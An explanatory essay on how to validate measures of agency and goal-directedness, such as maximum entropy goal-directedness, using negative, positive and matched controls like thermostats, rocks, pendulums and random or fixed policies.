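# Testing agency measures on thermostats, random policies and passive physical systems

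## What is an agency measure, and what does a negative control test?

An agency measure is a rule that takes a system's behaviour, or a model of that behaviour, and returns a number or a verdict on how far the system is an agent. Definitions of "agent" vary, but *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) adapts a common one from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. Under this definition, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and steers its experience in light of those goals. Many proposed measures score goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of some outcome explains what a system does. Goal-directedness is only one component of agency.

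Suppose a researcher has such a formula and tries it on a program that navigates a maze. The program heads for the exit from wherever it starts, and the formula returns a high score. That is encouraging, but a poor formula might also return a high score, because the score could reflect the program's pursuit of the exit, the regularity of its moves, or just the fact that it moves. So the researcher also applies the formula to a thermostat, which responds to its surroundings in a regular way too and usually brings the room to 20 degrees. A low score would suggest that the formula measures something the maze program has and the thermostat lacks. A high score would be harder to interpret, since people disagree about whether a thermostat is a very simple agent or not an agent at all.

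### Four kinds of measure

Nearly every proposal uses the terms "policy" and "utility function". A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At one junction, for example, the maze program might turn left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. A utility function represents a goal by giving each outcome a number, such as 1 if the program finishes at the exit and 0 if it finishes anywhere else.

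The most direct approach is to ask how well a goal predicts behaviour. The researcher supposes that the program is trying to reach the exit, works out which moves would follow, and compares them with the moves it makes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than uniform guessing does. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

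A goal can predict a system's behaviour well and still be unnecessary, if a mechanical rule predicts it just as well. The rule "heater on below 19 degrees, off above 21" describes a thermostat's behaviour, and it is not obvious what a goal would add. Some measures therefore test whether a goal or a mechanical rule explains the behaviour better. Orseau and colleagues proposed one in 2018 which, as MacDermott and colleagues describe it, infers from observed behaviour whether a system is an "agent" or "just a device".

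Measures of influence quantify how much a system's actions can change its surroundings, regardless of its goals or how it uses that ability. One of them, empowerment, is the largest amount of information that the available actions could transmit to the system's later surroundings. A thermostat has only two actions, heater on and heater off, so its empowerment has a low upper limit.

The remaining kind concerns whether the behaviour would adapt if its consequences changed. In the third post of the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with Mr Jones, who runs his sprinkler because water makes the grass green. If he had a type of grass that needed less water, he would probably water less, which would show that the effect on the grass was driving his behaviour. An experimenter could run the same test on a thermostat by replacing the heater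 behind the switch with a cooler and seeing whether the switching rule changes. The change has to come early enough for the system, or whatever process shapes the system, to respond to it. If the sprinkler breaks after Mr Jones has made up his mind, we learn nothing about his reasons.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

Agency measures need checking because goals are easy to find. For any behaviour, one can write a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, extends the point to every object in the universe, since each one perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

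For example, suppose a rock lies in a field for an hour, and let the utility function be 1 if it stays put the whole time and 0 otherwise. The rock scores 1, and a cleverer object could not have scored higher, so by this standard the rock "wants" to stay put and succeeds completely. If someone kicks it after forty minutes, we can change the function to reward lying still until the kick and then following the path the kick produces, and the rock again performs perfectly. Abel and colleagues suggest other goals that would fit, such as rolling down a hill or convincing all observers that it is a rock. They also point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.

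*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a formal version of this argument for Markov decision processes, the standard model in which a system moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. Given the states and actions but no rewards, any policy is optimal under some reward function. One such function applies a penalty of 1 to each action that the policy never takes in a given state, and nothing to the rest. If the policy is deterministic, with a single action for each state, every departure from it is penalised, so it is the only optimal policy. A uniform random policy picks every available action with equal probability, so no penalty ever applies, the reward is always zero, and every other policy is optimal too. The invented goal therefore determines a rock's behaviour exactly, because that behaviour is deterministic, but doesn't distinguish a random policy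 from any other. Abel and colleagues cite as a classical result that the zero reward is consistent with every system whose outputs count as decisions.

The rock's goal was written after watching the rock, so it doesn't help predict what the rock will do next. The reply to Shah similarly argues that knowing a twitching robot optimises *some* utility function does not help anyone predict its next twitch. But a measure that searches through all utility functions and reports the best fit will always find one tailored to the observed behaviour, so it will give the top score to the rock and the broken thermostat as well as the maze program.

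Every workable measure of goal-directedness therefore has to restrict the goals it allows. MacDermott and colleagues define goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions, such as its location in the maze but not its turns. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly weights reward functions by simplicity, for example by the share of states that carry any reward. Abel and colleagues object that such a principle always comes from outside the behaviour and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Even if the restriction has to come from outside, some restrictions may work better than others. Systems without goals are an obvious test, because a restriction that is too loose will still allow goals invented to fit their behaviour.

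### Negative, positive and matched controls

A negative control is a test case expected to lack the property being measured, so a sound measure should give it a low score. A positive control is expected to have the property and should score high. Laboratory scientists routinely use both. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that helps them resist antibiotics. The compounds are tested in small wells on a plate. Some of the other wells are negative controls, which receive no compound, so biofilm should grow freely there. The rest are positive controls, which receive an antibiotic known to block biofilm completely. If biofilm fails to grow in the negative controls or grows in the positive controls, something is wrong with the plate,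 and the results for the new compounds are unreliable too.

In tests of agency measures, the thermostat is a negative control, like the empty well, and the maze program is a positive control, like the antibiotic. Both are needed. A measure that returns zero for everything passes every negative control, including thermostats, rocks, pendulums and random policies, but it is worthless, and only a positive control can show this. A measure that always returns its maximum passes every positive control and fails every negative one.

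One control of each kind is not enough either. A measure that counts transistors would pass both negative controls and the positive one, although transistor count has nothing to do with agency. A rock and an old thermostat with a bimetallic strip have no transistors, and the computer that runs the maze program has billions. These controls are poorly chosen, because a rock differs from a maze program in nearly every respect and any of those differences could produce the gap in scores. The remedy is a matched control, a negative control that resembles the positive case in everything except the feature being tested. Here it could be the same computer in the same maze, running an arbitrary fixed policy, which is a deterministic rule drawn once at random and then followed without change. The transistor count would be the same for both programs, so the measure would fail this control.

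Researchers have built matched controls of this sort for artificial systems. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) compares small neural systems whose actions depend on their internal state with systems whose "actions" are noise. The noise matches the real actions in mean, variance and autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles the one before), so only the causal link from state to action is missing. For research on how neural networks work internally, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis on a network of the same design with randomised weights.

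Epidemiologists state the requirement more strictly. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) reviews two definitions. Under the older one, a valid negative control must have no causal link to the thing under study and must be open to the same sources of bias. The rock meets only the first condition. Agency researchers also have no independent test to show that a system lacks agency. The biologist knows that the empty well holds no compound, but an agency researcher has to judge that a thermostat lacks agency. A high score is therefore a reason to doubt that judgement as well as the formula.

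A high score on a system taken to lack agency is a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a well-known brain-imaging case. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that the standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotional content. This was a false positive, which arose because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Agency measures are likely to go wrong in other ways, and *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) names two of them, mistaking motion for control and mistaking structure that comes from outside the system for choice.

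Pass or fail is also a crude way to read a score. Calibration is how well scores correspond to the presence or degree of the property, including where zero and any threshold lie. Suppose the maze program scores 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether that is high depends on what systems without goals tend to score, and testing one thermostat is not enough to find out. Bots and colleagues describe a method from drug research that uses many negative controls, 37 in one application and 67 in another, to estimate how large a spurious effect usually is. Researchers could do the same here by scoring a few hundred arbitrary fixed policies in the same maze. If a tenth of them reach 0.4, the program's score is weak evidence of agency. Bots and colleagues also advise researchers to state beforehand what they will count as a null result. This is especially important for agency measures, because researchers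 can always respond to a thermostat's high score by deciding that the thermostat is an agent.

### Entropy and mutual information

Many agency measures report their scores in units of information, which a coin is enough to explain. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome. To compute it, multiply the probability of each possible result by the logarithm of that probability, add up the products and reverse the sign:

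H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats. A coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.72 bits, or 0.50 nats, and a coin with two heads has zero entropy.

Policies have entropy in the same sense. At a junction with two exits, a uniform random policy has 1 bit of entropy, like a fair coin; with four exits it has 2 bits, or 1.39 nats. An arbitrary fixed policy is drawn at random but has zero entropy, because once drawn it always takes the same action in the same place. These two policies are different negative controls, and a measure may handle one well and the other badly.

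Entropy also limits prediction. A forecaster who gives each side of a coin a probability of one half scores the logarithm of one half, −0.69 nats, on every toss. With the 80 per cent coin, a forecaster who knows the bias averages −0.50, a gain of 0.19 nats per toss. With a fair coin, no forecaster can do better than guessing in the long run. A uniform random policy should therefore score zero on a measure of how much assuming a goal improves predictions over guessing.

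Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. If a friend watches a fair coin toss and reports the result truthfully, the report and the coin share 1 bit. If the friend gets it wrong one time in five, they share 0.28 bits, and if the friend tosses a second coin and reports that instead, they share nothing. Influence is measured as the mutual information between an action and the later state of the surroundings. If a fair coin decides whether a lamp's switch is on or off, the switch and the lamp share 1 bit, the most that two positions allow, even though no goal is involved. A uniform random policy is therefore a poor negative control for a measure of influence, though it is a natural one for a measure of goal-directedness. If the switch stays on all day, the mutual information falls to zero, because there is no uncertainty left to remove. Empowerment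 would still be 1 bit, because it measures how much information the actions could carry.

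## Why are thermostats, random behaviour and falling rocks taken to lack agency?

To use a system as a negative control, researchers need reasons for calling it a non-agent that do not depend on the measure being tested. If they call a thermostat a non-agent because the measure gives it a low score, that score is not evidence that the measure works. The independent reasons differ between random policies, rocks and thermostats.

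Random policies are the most certain to lack agency, because the experimenter makes them. A uniform random policy ignores what its actions lead to, so no outcome can be guiding it. An arbitrary fixed policy is a less certain case. The experimenter draws it without regard to the exit of the maze, but if the route to the exit passes three junctions with two turnings each, one draw in eight will lead there by luck. From that starting point, the lucky policy moves exactly like a program built to find the exit, and only how it was chosen distinguishes it as having no goal. This is another reason to test many arbitrary policies.

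Rocks and thermostats cannot be labelled non-agents this way, because nobody designs a rock and engineers design thermostats to bring about an outcome. The reasons for denying them agency come from a dispute among philosophers and engineers that began in the 1940s.

### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose using only an object's inputs and outputs. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

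They define behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. It is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. All other active behaviour is purposeless, or "random". Purposeful behaviour is also "teleological" if it uses negative feedback, so that the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next.

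A falling rock fails at the energy step. A roulette wheel fails at the next one, and Rosenblueth and colleagues give it as an example of a machine designed for purposelessness. They do not discuss thermostats, but they accept a similar machine, the torpedo that steers towards its target. A thermostat with its heater passes every step, because cold air triggers the heater without supplying its heat, the final condition is a room at 20 degrees, and the difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees controls the switch. By this definition, the rock and the random device are sound negative controls for purpose, and the thermostat is a positive one.

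However, the energy step also rules out some behaviour that seems goal-directed. Besides the thrown object, the paper's example of passive behaviour is a soaring bird, which uses energy that remains in the air around it. If a rock is goalless because it lacks an energy source, then a hawk circling on a rising current while it looks for prey would be goalless too.

The goal step can admit systems it is meant to exclude. Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude clocks because a clock's movement has no specific final condition. But an observer could name one, such as both hands pointing to twelve, which the clock reaches twice a day. They admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" made their definition vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful.

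The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the wording of this definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that even a perfectly static object "behaves" under it if the things around it move, so a rock in a field behaves whenever a cow walks past. The original text also describes the final condition as a "correlation" with another object, which Taylor took to mean only that the two stand in some mutual relation. A wind-up toy is active because it runs on its own spring, and if it crosses the floor, hits a table leg and stops, it ends in a definite spatial relation to the leg. An observer may interpret this as a journey to the table leg, and the toy then meets the definition of purpose even though nobody intended it to. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, with some irritation, that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper.

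Requiring negative feedback for goal-directedness excludes the clock and the toy, since no signal from noon corrects the clock and none from the table leg steers the toy. It also excludes people who seek something that does not exist. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, recall Scheffler's 1959 objection that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, which cannot send back signals.

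### Persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, defended the idea that physical systems can have goals in an ordinary causal sense. He relied on two features of behaviour, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is the ability to reach the goal from many starting points or by many routes. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau illustrates both with the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90 per cent water. If an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles adjust how fast they release water into it, until the level returns to 90 per cent.

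A marble in a bowl is both plastic and persistent if the bottom of the bowl is taken as its goal. It is plastic because it ends up there wherever on the side it is released, and persistent because it still ends up there if someone flicks it while it rolls. A pendulum with some friction likewise settles at its lowest point after the wind disturbs it. The 1943 energy criterion would have excluded both objects, because their energy comes from whoever lifted or pushed them, but persistence and plasticity are defined without reference to energy.

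Nagel himself wrote that if every such system counted, nearly all processes would be goal-directed and the term would distinguish nothing. He therefore also required that the variables governing the system be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment does not restrict the values of the others. Bedau considers several readings of this requirement, and a later suggestion about complexity, and finds fault with each.

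| Requirement added to persistence and plasticity | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets it |
| The restoring forces also act in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail it, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
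| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most genuine goal-directed systems fail it, because their restoring forces match the disturbance |
| The system's own structure makes the forces balance | A marble in a bowl meets it, because the balance disappears if someone shatters the bowl |
| The link between disturbance and correction is complex and indirect | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum meets it |

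The structure requirement is the most plausible of these. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the link between them comes from how the engineer built the machine and not from the laws of nature alone. But a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl also depends on the bowl's structure. Bedau imagines a system that meets the complexity requirement, in which two pendulums are coupled by a rubber band whose temperature changes with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

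Much of this argument depends on the intuition that adding a magnet or a rubber band to a pendulum cannot give it a goal. This is hard to deny for any single addition, but a long enough series of additions could presumably turn a pendulum into a guided missile, which Bedau regards as goal-directed. The six failures are therefore good evidence against these six requirements, but weaker evidence that no structural requirement could succeed.

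Bedau's own explanation is that a marble rolling in a bowl lacks a goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. He imagines an animal with a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance. This marble rolls just as the first one does, but it helps the animal stay upright and belongs to a goal-directed system. If he is right, the two marbles are a matched control that exposes a problem for agency measures. They move identically, so any formula that uses only the marble's motion must give them the same score, and one of the two scores will be wrong. Bedau also counts a governed steam engine as goal-directed, partly because it benefits the people who use it. By the same reasoning, a thermostat in an occupied house would qualify, and one that heats an abandoned building might not.

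### Turning the two features into numbers

Lee and McShea put the search for a definition aside and measured persistence and plasticity in systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves the system makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the share of moves that would do so by chance, given walls and other constraints. On an open line, R is one half. A system that always approaches the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of a graph of path length against starting distance. If every path is as short as possible, the slope and the score are both 1. Detours that grow with distance lower the score. Random movement gives no stable slope, so this scale has no natural zero for a random policy.

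The researchers tried the formulas on the bacterium *E. coli* and on one human. The bacteria swam in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. Of some 265,000 half-second moves, about 52 per cent went up the gradient in most parts of the channel, which gives a persistence of about 0.04. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the researchers set the finishing line. The human had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid, and did so 40 times. His persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within four grid units of the source, and his plasticity was only 0.18.

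The same experiment contains something close to a negative control. On average the man first felt the heat 3.9 units away, so on most runs he had no information about the goal beyond that distance. His persistence should have dropped to zero there, but between 4 and 12 units it ranged from 0.09 to 0.26, which is above the bacteria's score in a gradient they could sense. Lee and McShea suggest that he avoided the edges of the plate and headed for unexplored ground, which took him towards the source more often than their value of R allowed for. He had a goal, but his score at those distances came from the shape of the plate and his way of searching it, because he could not yet feel the heat.

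They did not test a rock, a pendulum or a thermostat, but the formulas are easy to apply. A rock dropped into a well gets closer to the bottom at every moment, so G/N is 1 and persistence is 1. Its path is exactly as long as its starting distance, so plasticity is also 1. The rock gets the maximum on both scales and scores higher than the human and the bacteria. The only way to avoid this result is to treat gravity as a constraint on the space. Then a randomly moving object would fall too, R becomes 1, and the formula divides zero by zero.

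A pendulum's persistence depends on when the observer stops watching. It is 1 if the run ends when the bob first reaches its lowest point, but over a longer run the bob spends almost as much time moving away from that point as towards it. Assuming small swings, drag proportional to speed and R at one half, a pendulum that loses a third of its swing in each cycle scores about 0.04, the same as *E. coli*. A thermostat's score depends on the room's temperature. In a room at 15 degrees, persistence is 1 because every minute of heating brings the temperature closer to 20. Once the temperature drifts between 19 and 21 at steady rates, persistence is 0 because half the movement is towards 20 and half away from it.

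The two features therefore cannot be used to label negative controls, and anyone who wants to exclude the rock needs another reason. This does not refute Lee and McShea, who set no cut-off and warn that the numbers alone cannot show whether a system is goal-directed.

### Goal-directed without being an agent

In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling in a well is minimally goal-directed, but deny that this makes it an agent. In their theory, goal-directed behaviour always involves a small thing guided by a larger "field" that surrounds it. Gravity guides the rock, and light from the sky guides a dung beetle as it walks away from a dung pile. Agency depends on where the field lies. A system guided by an external field is merely goal-directed, but a system that contains both the field and the part it guides is directing itself.

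They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one out to sea however hard he swims, while the other swims out to escape some noisy children. A record of their positions might look the same, but only the second swimmer's wants control his movement. A falling rock is like the first swimmer, except that it has no inner parts that could even struggle. The rock can therefore be labelled as lacking agency based on its internal structure, without relying on any formula that scores behaviour.

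Babcock and McShea say at one point that the rock is not agential, but at another that it has little agency, and elsewhere that it is "negligibly agential". They think agency comes in degrees, roughly according to how many layers of guidance a system contains, and that nonliving things can have some. In their view, a hurricane has a little because its rotating winds direct the eye within it.

Babcock and McShea's theory also challenges the assumption that random behaviour lacks agency. Outside a food gradient, a bacterium tumbles and swims in no particular overall direction. They hold that it then has more agency than when it is following food, because nothing outside it is steering it. They say the same of a dung beetle when a shield over its head hides the sky and it wanders aimlessly. If they are right, aimless movement is good evidence that a system is not pursuing an outcome, but no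 evidence that it lacks agency. A uniform random policy would still be a sound negative control for goal-directedness, but its label for agency would depend on what produced the random choices, so a coin and a bacterium would be labelled differently.

### Is a thermostat an agent?

The disagreement over thermostats is about how much a system must do to count as an agent, not about how thermostats work. In *Teleology*, Tugby says that the thermostats in his home are arguably goal-directed systems, but that not every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent. Lee and McShea instead describe the thermostat as making the temperature of the house behave in a goal-directed way, so the temperature has the goal and the thermostat is part of what guides it.

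Daniel Dennett considered the thermostat a borderline case. He viewed goals as aids to prediction, so on his view "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is a legitimate description. He saw no sharp line between such devices and systems with real beliefs and desires.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper with no experiments, Ferreira (2026) argues that agency requires more than simple feedback. In Ferreira's view, an agent must perceive its situation, hold commitments, judge what matters at the moment, observe limits on what it may do, and revise all of these in light of what happens next. A system that lacks any of these five elements is not an agent. Ferreira credits the 1943 paper with showing how a machine can pursue a target, but objects that feedback does not explain which of several possible targets should matter or whether to act at all at a given moment.

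An ordinary thermostat meets few of the conditions on this list. It senses the temperature, and its setting is perhaps a commitment, though the householder chose it. But it has only one target, so it never has to judge what matters, and it never revises the setting in response to what happens in the room. One could also exclude it because its switching rule would stay the same if an engineer replaced the heater with a cooler.

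These are reasonable grounds, but they can make a test circular. Suppose a researcher labels the thermostat a non-agent because it never revises its behaviour, then tests a measure that scores how readily a system revises its behaviour when the consequences change. A low score confirms that the measure detects a lack of revision, which is worth knowing, but it isn't evidence that revision makes something an agent. The same problem arises if the researcher labels the rock a non-agent because it has no internal control, and the measure counts layers of internal control. A label is most useful when it is based on something other than the feature the measure scores.

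### Zero tests and ranking tests

A zero test requires an agency measure to give a control, such as a thermostat, the lowest score on its scale. This assumes that a thermostat has no agency, which Dennett would not grant. A ranking test assumes only that a thermostat has less agency than a mouse, so the thermostat need only score below the mouse. People can accept that assumption whether they consider the thermostat a very simple agent or no agent at all.

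Several of these accounts give an order against which a measure can be tested. Babcock and McShea rank a rock below a bacterium, a bacterium below a beetle and a beetle below a human being. Rosenblueth and colleagues grade purposeful behaviour by how far it relies on prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, a cat runs to where the mouse will be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. A thermostat that reacts only to the current temperature would rank with the amoeba. Ferreira also treats agency as a matter of degree once a system has all five elements.

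A test that ranks only two systems is easy to pass. A formula unrelated to agency has an even chance of placing the mouse above the thermostat, and it passes whether the scores are 0.1 and 0.9 or 0.80 and 0.81. Ranking five systems is harder, since a random order has only a 1 in 120 chance of being right. But a formula that counted working parts would still rank the systems from rock to human correctly, much as the transistor count passed its controls. Pairs matched for number of parts would avoid this, but researchers can disagree about which system in a pair has more agency. Babcock and McShea attribute more agency to the wandering bacterium than to the same bacterium in a food gradient. They expect that Moreno and Mossio, who tie agency to how an organism maintains itself, would not call the wandering agential.

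Ranking tests also suit measures of agency better than measures of goal-directedness. A mouse gets hungry or scared and changes its mind, while a thermostat in a cold room keeps heating towards one temperature, so the thermostat may well score higher on persistence alone. In Lee and McShea's figures, the human scores higher than the bacteria on persistence but lower on plasticity. They draw no conclusion from this because a heated plate and a chemical channel are such different settings. A fair ranking would require comparable tasks, which are difficult to arrange for a mouse and a thermostat.

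## Do goal-directedness scores fall to zero for random behaviour?

MEG, the measure from MacDermott and colleagues, gives a uniform random policy a score of exactly zero. The significance of this result depends on why the score is zero.

### How MEG produces a score

MacDermott and colleagues explain MEG with a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. The mouse moves left or right and either gets the cheese or misses it.

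The researcher first chooses a decision to examine and a target it might aim at. Here the decision is the mouse's move, and the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese. The researcher expresses the suspected goal as a utility function that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The next step is to predict how a mouse with that goal would move. A perfect mouse would always go towards the cheese, but a mouse that sometimes fails can have the same goal, so MEG covers every achievable level of success. For each level, it uses the most random policy (the one with the highest entropy) that achieves it. For example, a mouse could get the cheese 80 per cent of the time by always succeeding on the left and succeeding 60 per cent of the time on the right, but wanting cheese would not explain the difference. The most random policy goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time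 on each side.

In all these policies, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the action's expected utility and β measures how strongly the goal governs the choice. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. A negative β describes a mouse that avoids the cheese. A success rate of 80 per cent corresponds to a β of about 0.69.

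The last step compares these predictions with what the mouse really does. MEG takes the β that predicts the moves best and subtracts what uniform guessing would have scored:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log p(move) − log(1 / number of moves available)]

Here p(move) is the probability that the policy with that β assigns to the mouse's actual move. If there are several decisions, the total gain is the sum of their gains.

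A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so the best prediction scores log 1, which is 0. Giving each of the two sides an equal chance scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness score is the difference, 0.69 nats. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and a mouse that picks a side at random scores 0.

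Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so 0.69, the highest score the mouse can get, would be low in a task with fifty moves.

### Why a uniform random policy always scores zero

The random mouse's MEG score is provably zero. The score can't be negative, because uniform guessing is one of the predictions MEG can use (at β = 0). It can't be positive either, because no prediction does better than guessing, as with the fair coin. This holds for any goal, so the score stays at zero even if a computer searches thousands of goals for the best fit. A reward of zero everywhere makes a random policy optimal, but it also gives a score of zero because it leads to the same predictions as guessing.

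However, this control tells us little about MEG, because MEG cannot fail it. A correct program would return zero for the random mouse even if MEG were a poor guide to goal-directedness in every other case. The test can expose mistakes in the code or in how the researcher estimates the score, but not in the idea behind MEG.

The definition also guarantees a score of zero for any target that the system's actions cannot affect. If the cheese is behind glass, the mouse scores zero for getting it, even if it presses against the glass on the correct side every time. Most people would say this mouse wants the cheese. The researcher could still detect this by choosing a target the mouse can affect, such as how close it gets to the cheese.

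### Adding random moves in CliffWorld

Partly random behaviour is a more informative test, because the definition does not fix the score in advance. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. It gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 on any other square. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would.

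The researchers took the best policy for this task and replaced a share of its moves with random ones. They computed two scores for each mixture. The known-goal score uses the task's own rewards. For the fitted-goal score, they used a small neural network to search for the rewards over squares that best predict the agent's moves.

| Share of random moves | Known-goal score | Fitted-goal score |
|---|---|---|
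| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall by a factor of nearly 300 from the first row to the last. This is good evidence that MEG tracks the loss of goal-directedness as behaviour becomes more random.

The known-goal score rises slightly at the end, from 0.001 to 0.008. Sampling error cannot explain this, because the calculation involves no sampling. The calculation may have stopped a little short of the best β, or the rise may be real. An agent can score as highly on MEG for reliably doing worse than chance as for reliably doing better, and one that keeps trying to walk past a cliff while making mostly random moves might do worse than one that moves at random throughout.

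The fitted-goal score is higher in every row, and about eleven times higher in the first. This is partly because the fitted score is the maximum over all the reward functions that the network can represent. If the real rewards are among them, the maximum cannot be lower than the known-goal score. The search can miss the best fit, so MacDermott and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound. The search evidently missed the best fit in a second experiment, where the best policy with no random moves scored 37.8 for the known goal and 34.3 for the fitted one.

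The gap in the first row is too large for logic alone to explain. If the two experiments used the same task, making a tenth of the moves random cut the known-goal score from 37.8 to 2.4. A likely reason is that MEG's predictions make serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones. An agent that slips at random is as likely to slip beside the cliff as in the open, and MEG can only allow for those falls by assuming that the goal influences the agent weakly. A fitted goal can give falling off the cliff a smaller penalty and so predict the same moves better.

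The second experiment also widened the goal from one square to two, three and then four. The known-goal score for the best policy went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and then 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the overall fall to the task getting easier, since more policies do well on an easier task and doing well is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The fitted-goal score stayed between 32 and 36. The best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the real rewards do.

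Here the search found a narrower version of a goal the policy did have. The same search could also give a high score to a system with no goal. The CliffWorld experiment does not test this, because every policy in it was a more or less noisy version of the best one.

### Arbitrary fixed policies

An arbitrary fixed policy is a harder control than a uniform random one, because it has no goal but is perfectly predictable. The mouse has four possible fixed policies: towards the cheese, away from it, always left and always right. MacDermott and colleagues do not report scores for all four, but they are easy to calculate from the definition. The table gives the scores for three choices of target.

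| Policy | Getting the cheese | Where the mouse ends up | Where the mouse ends up and where the cheese was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average of the four | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose someone picks one of the four policies at random, and the target is getting the cheese. The mouse will get the maximum score of 0.69 half the time, and the average score is 0.35, although nobody chose the policy to get the cheese. One of the two high-scoring policies makes the mouse run away from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of MEG that would give this policy −0.69. The average would then be 0, but one pick in four would still score 0.69 by luck.

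The mouse that always turns left scores zero in the first column but gets the maximum when the target is its final position. In the last column every fixed policy gets the maximum, because the utility function can reward whatever the mouse does in each situation. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that with a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. The same problem applies to a thermostat, which also follows a fixed rule.

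The mouse's world is unusually small, which makes a high score by luck more likely. Suppose the mouse meets ten situations equally often, and can go towards the cheese or away from it in each. A random policy will usually go towards the cheese in about half of them. By the same calculation, the average score for getting the cheese falls to 0.05, and only one policy in 512 gets the full 0.69. So if the researcher fixes the goal beforehand and tests enough situations, MEG separates a cheese-seeking mouse from nearly all arbitrary ones. But if the goal can set a separate reward for each move in each situation, the average stays at 0.69 however many situations there are.

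The fitted-goal score in CliffWorld lies somewhere between these extremes. The rewards can differ from square to square, which leaves plenty of room to tailor them to a policy, but they cannot reward moves directly. Scoring many arbitrary fixed policies on the same grid would show how far the rewards can be tailored. This should be feasible, since the fitted score already requires running many policies in the environment.

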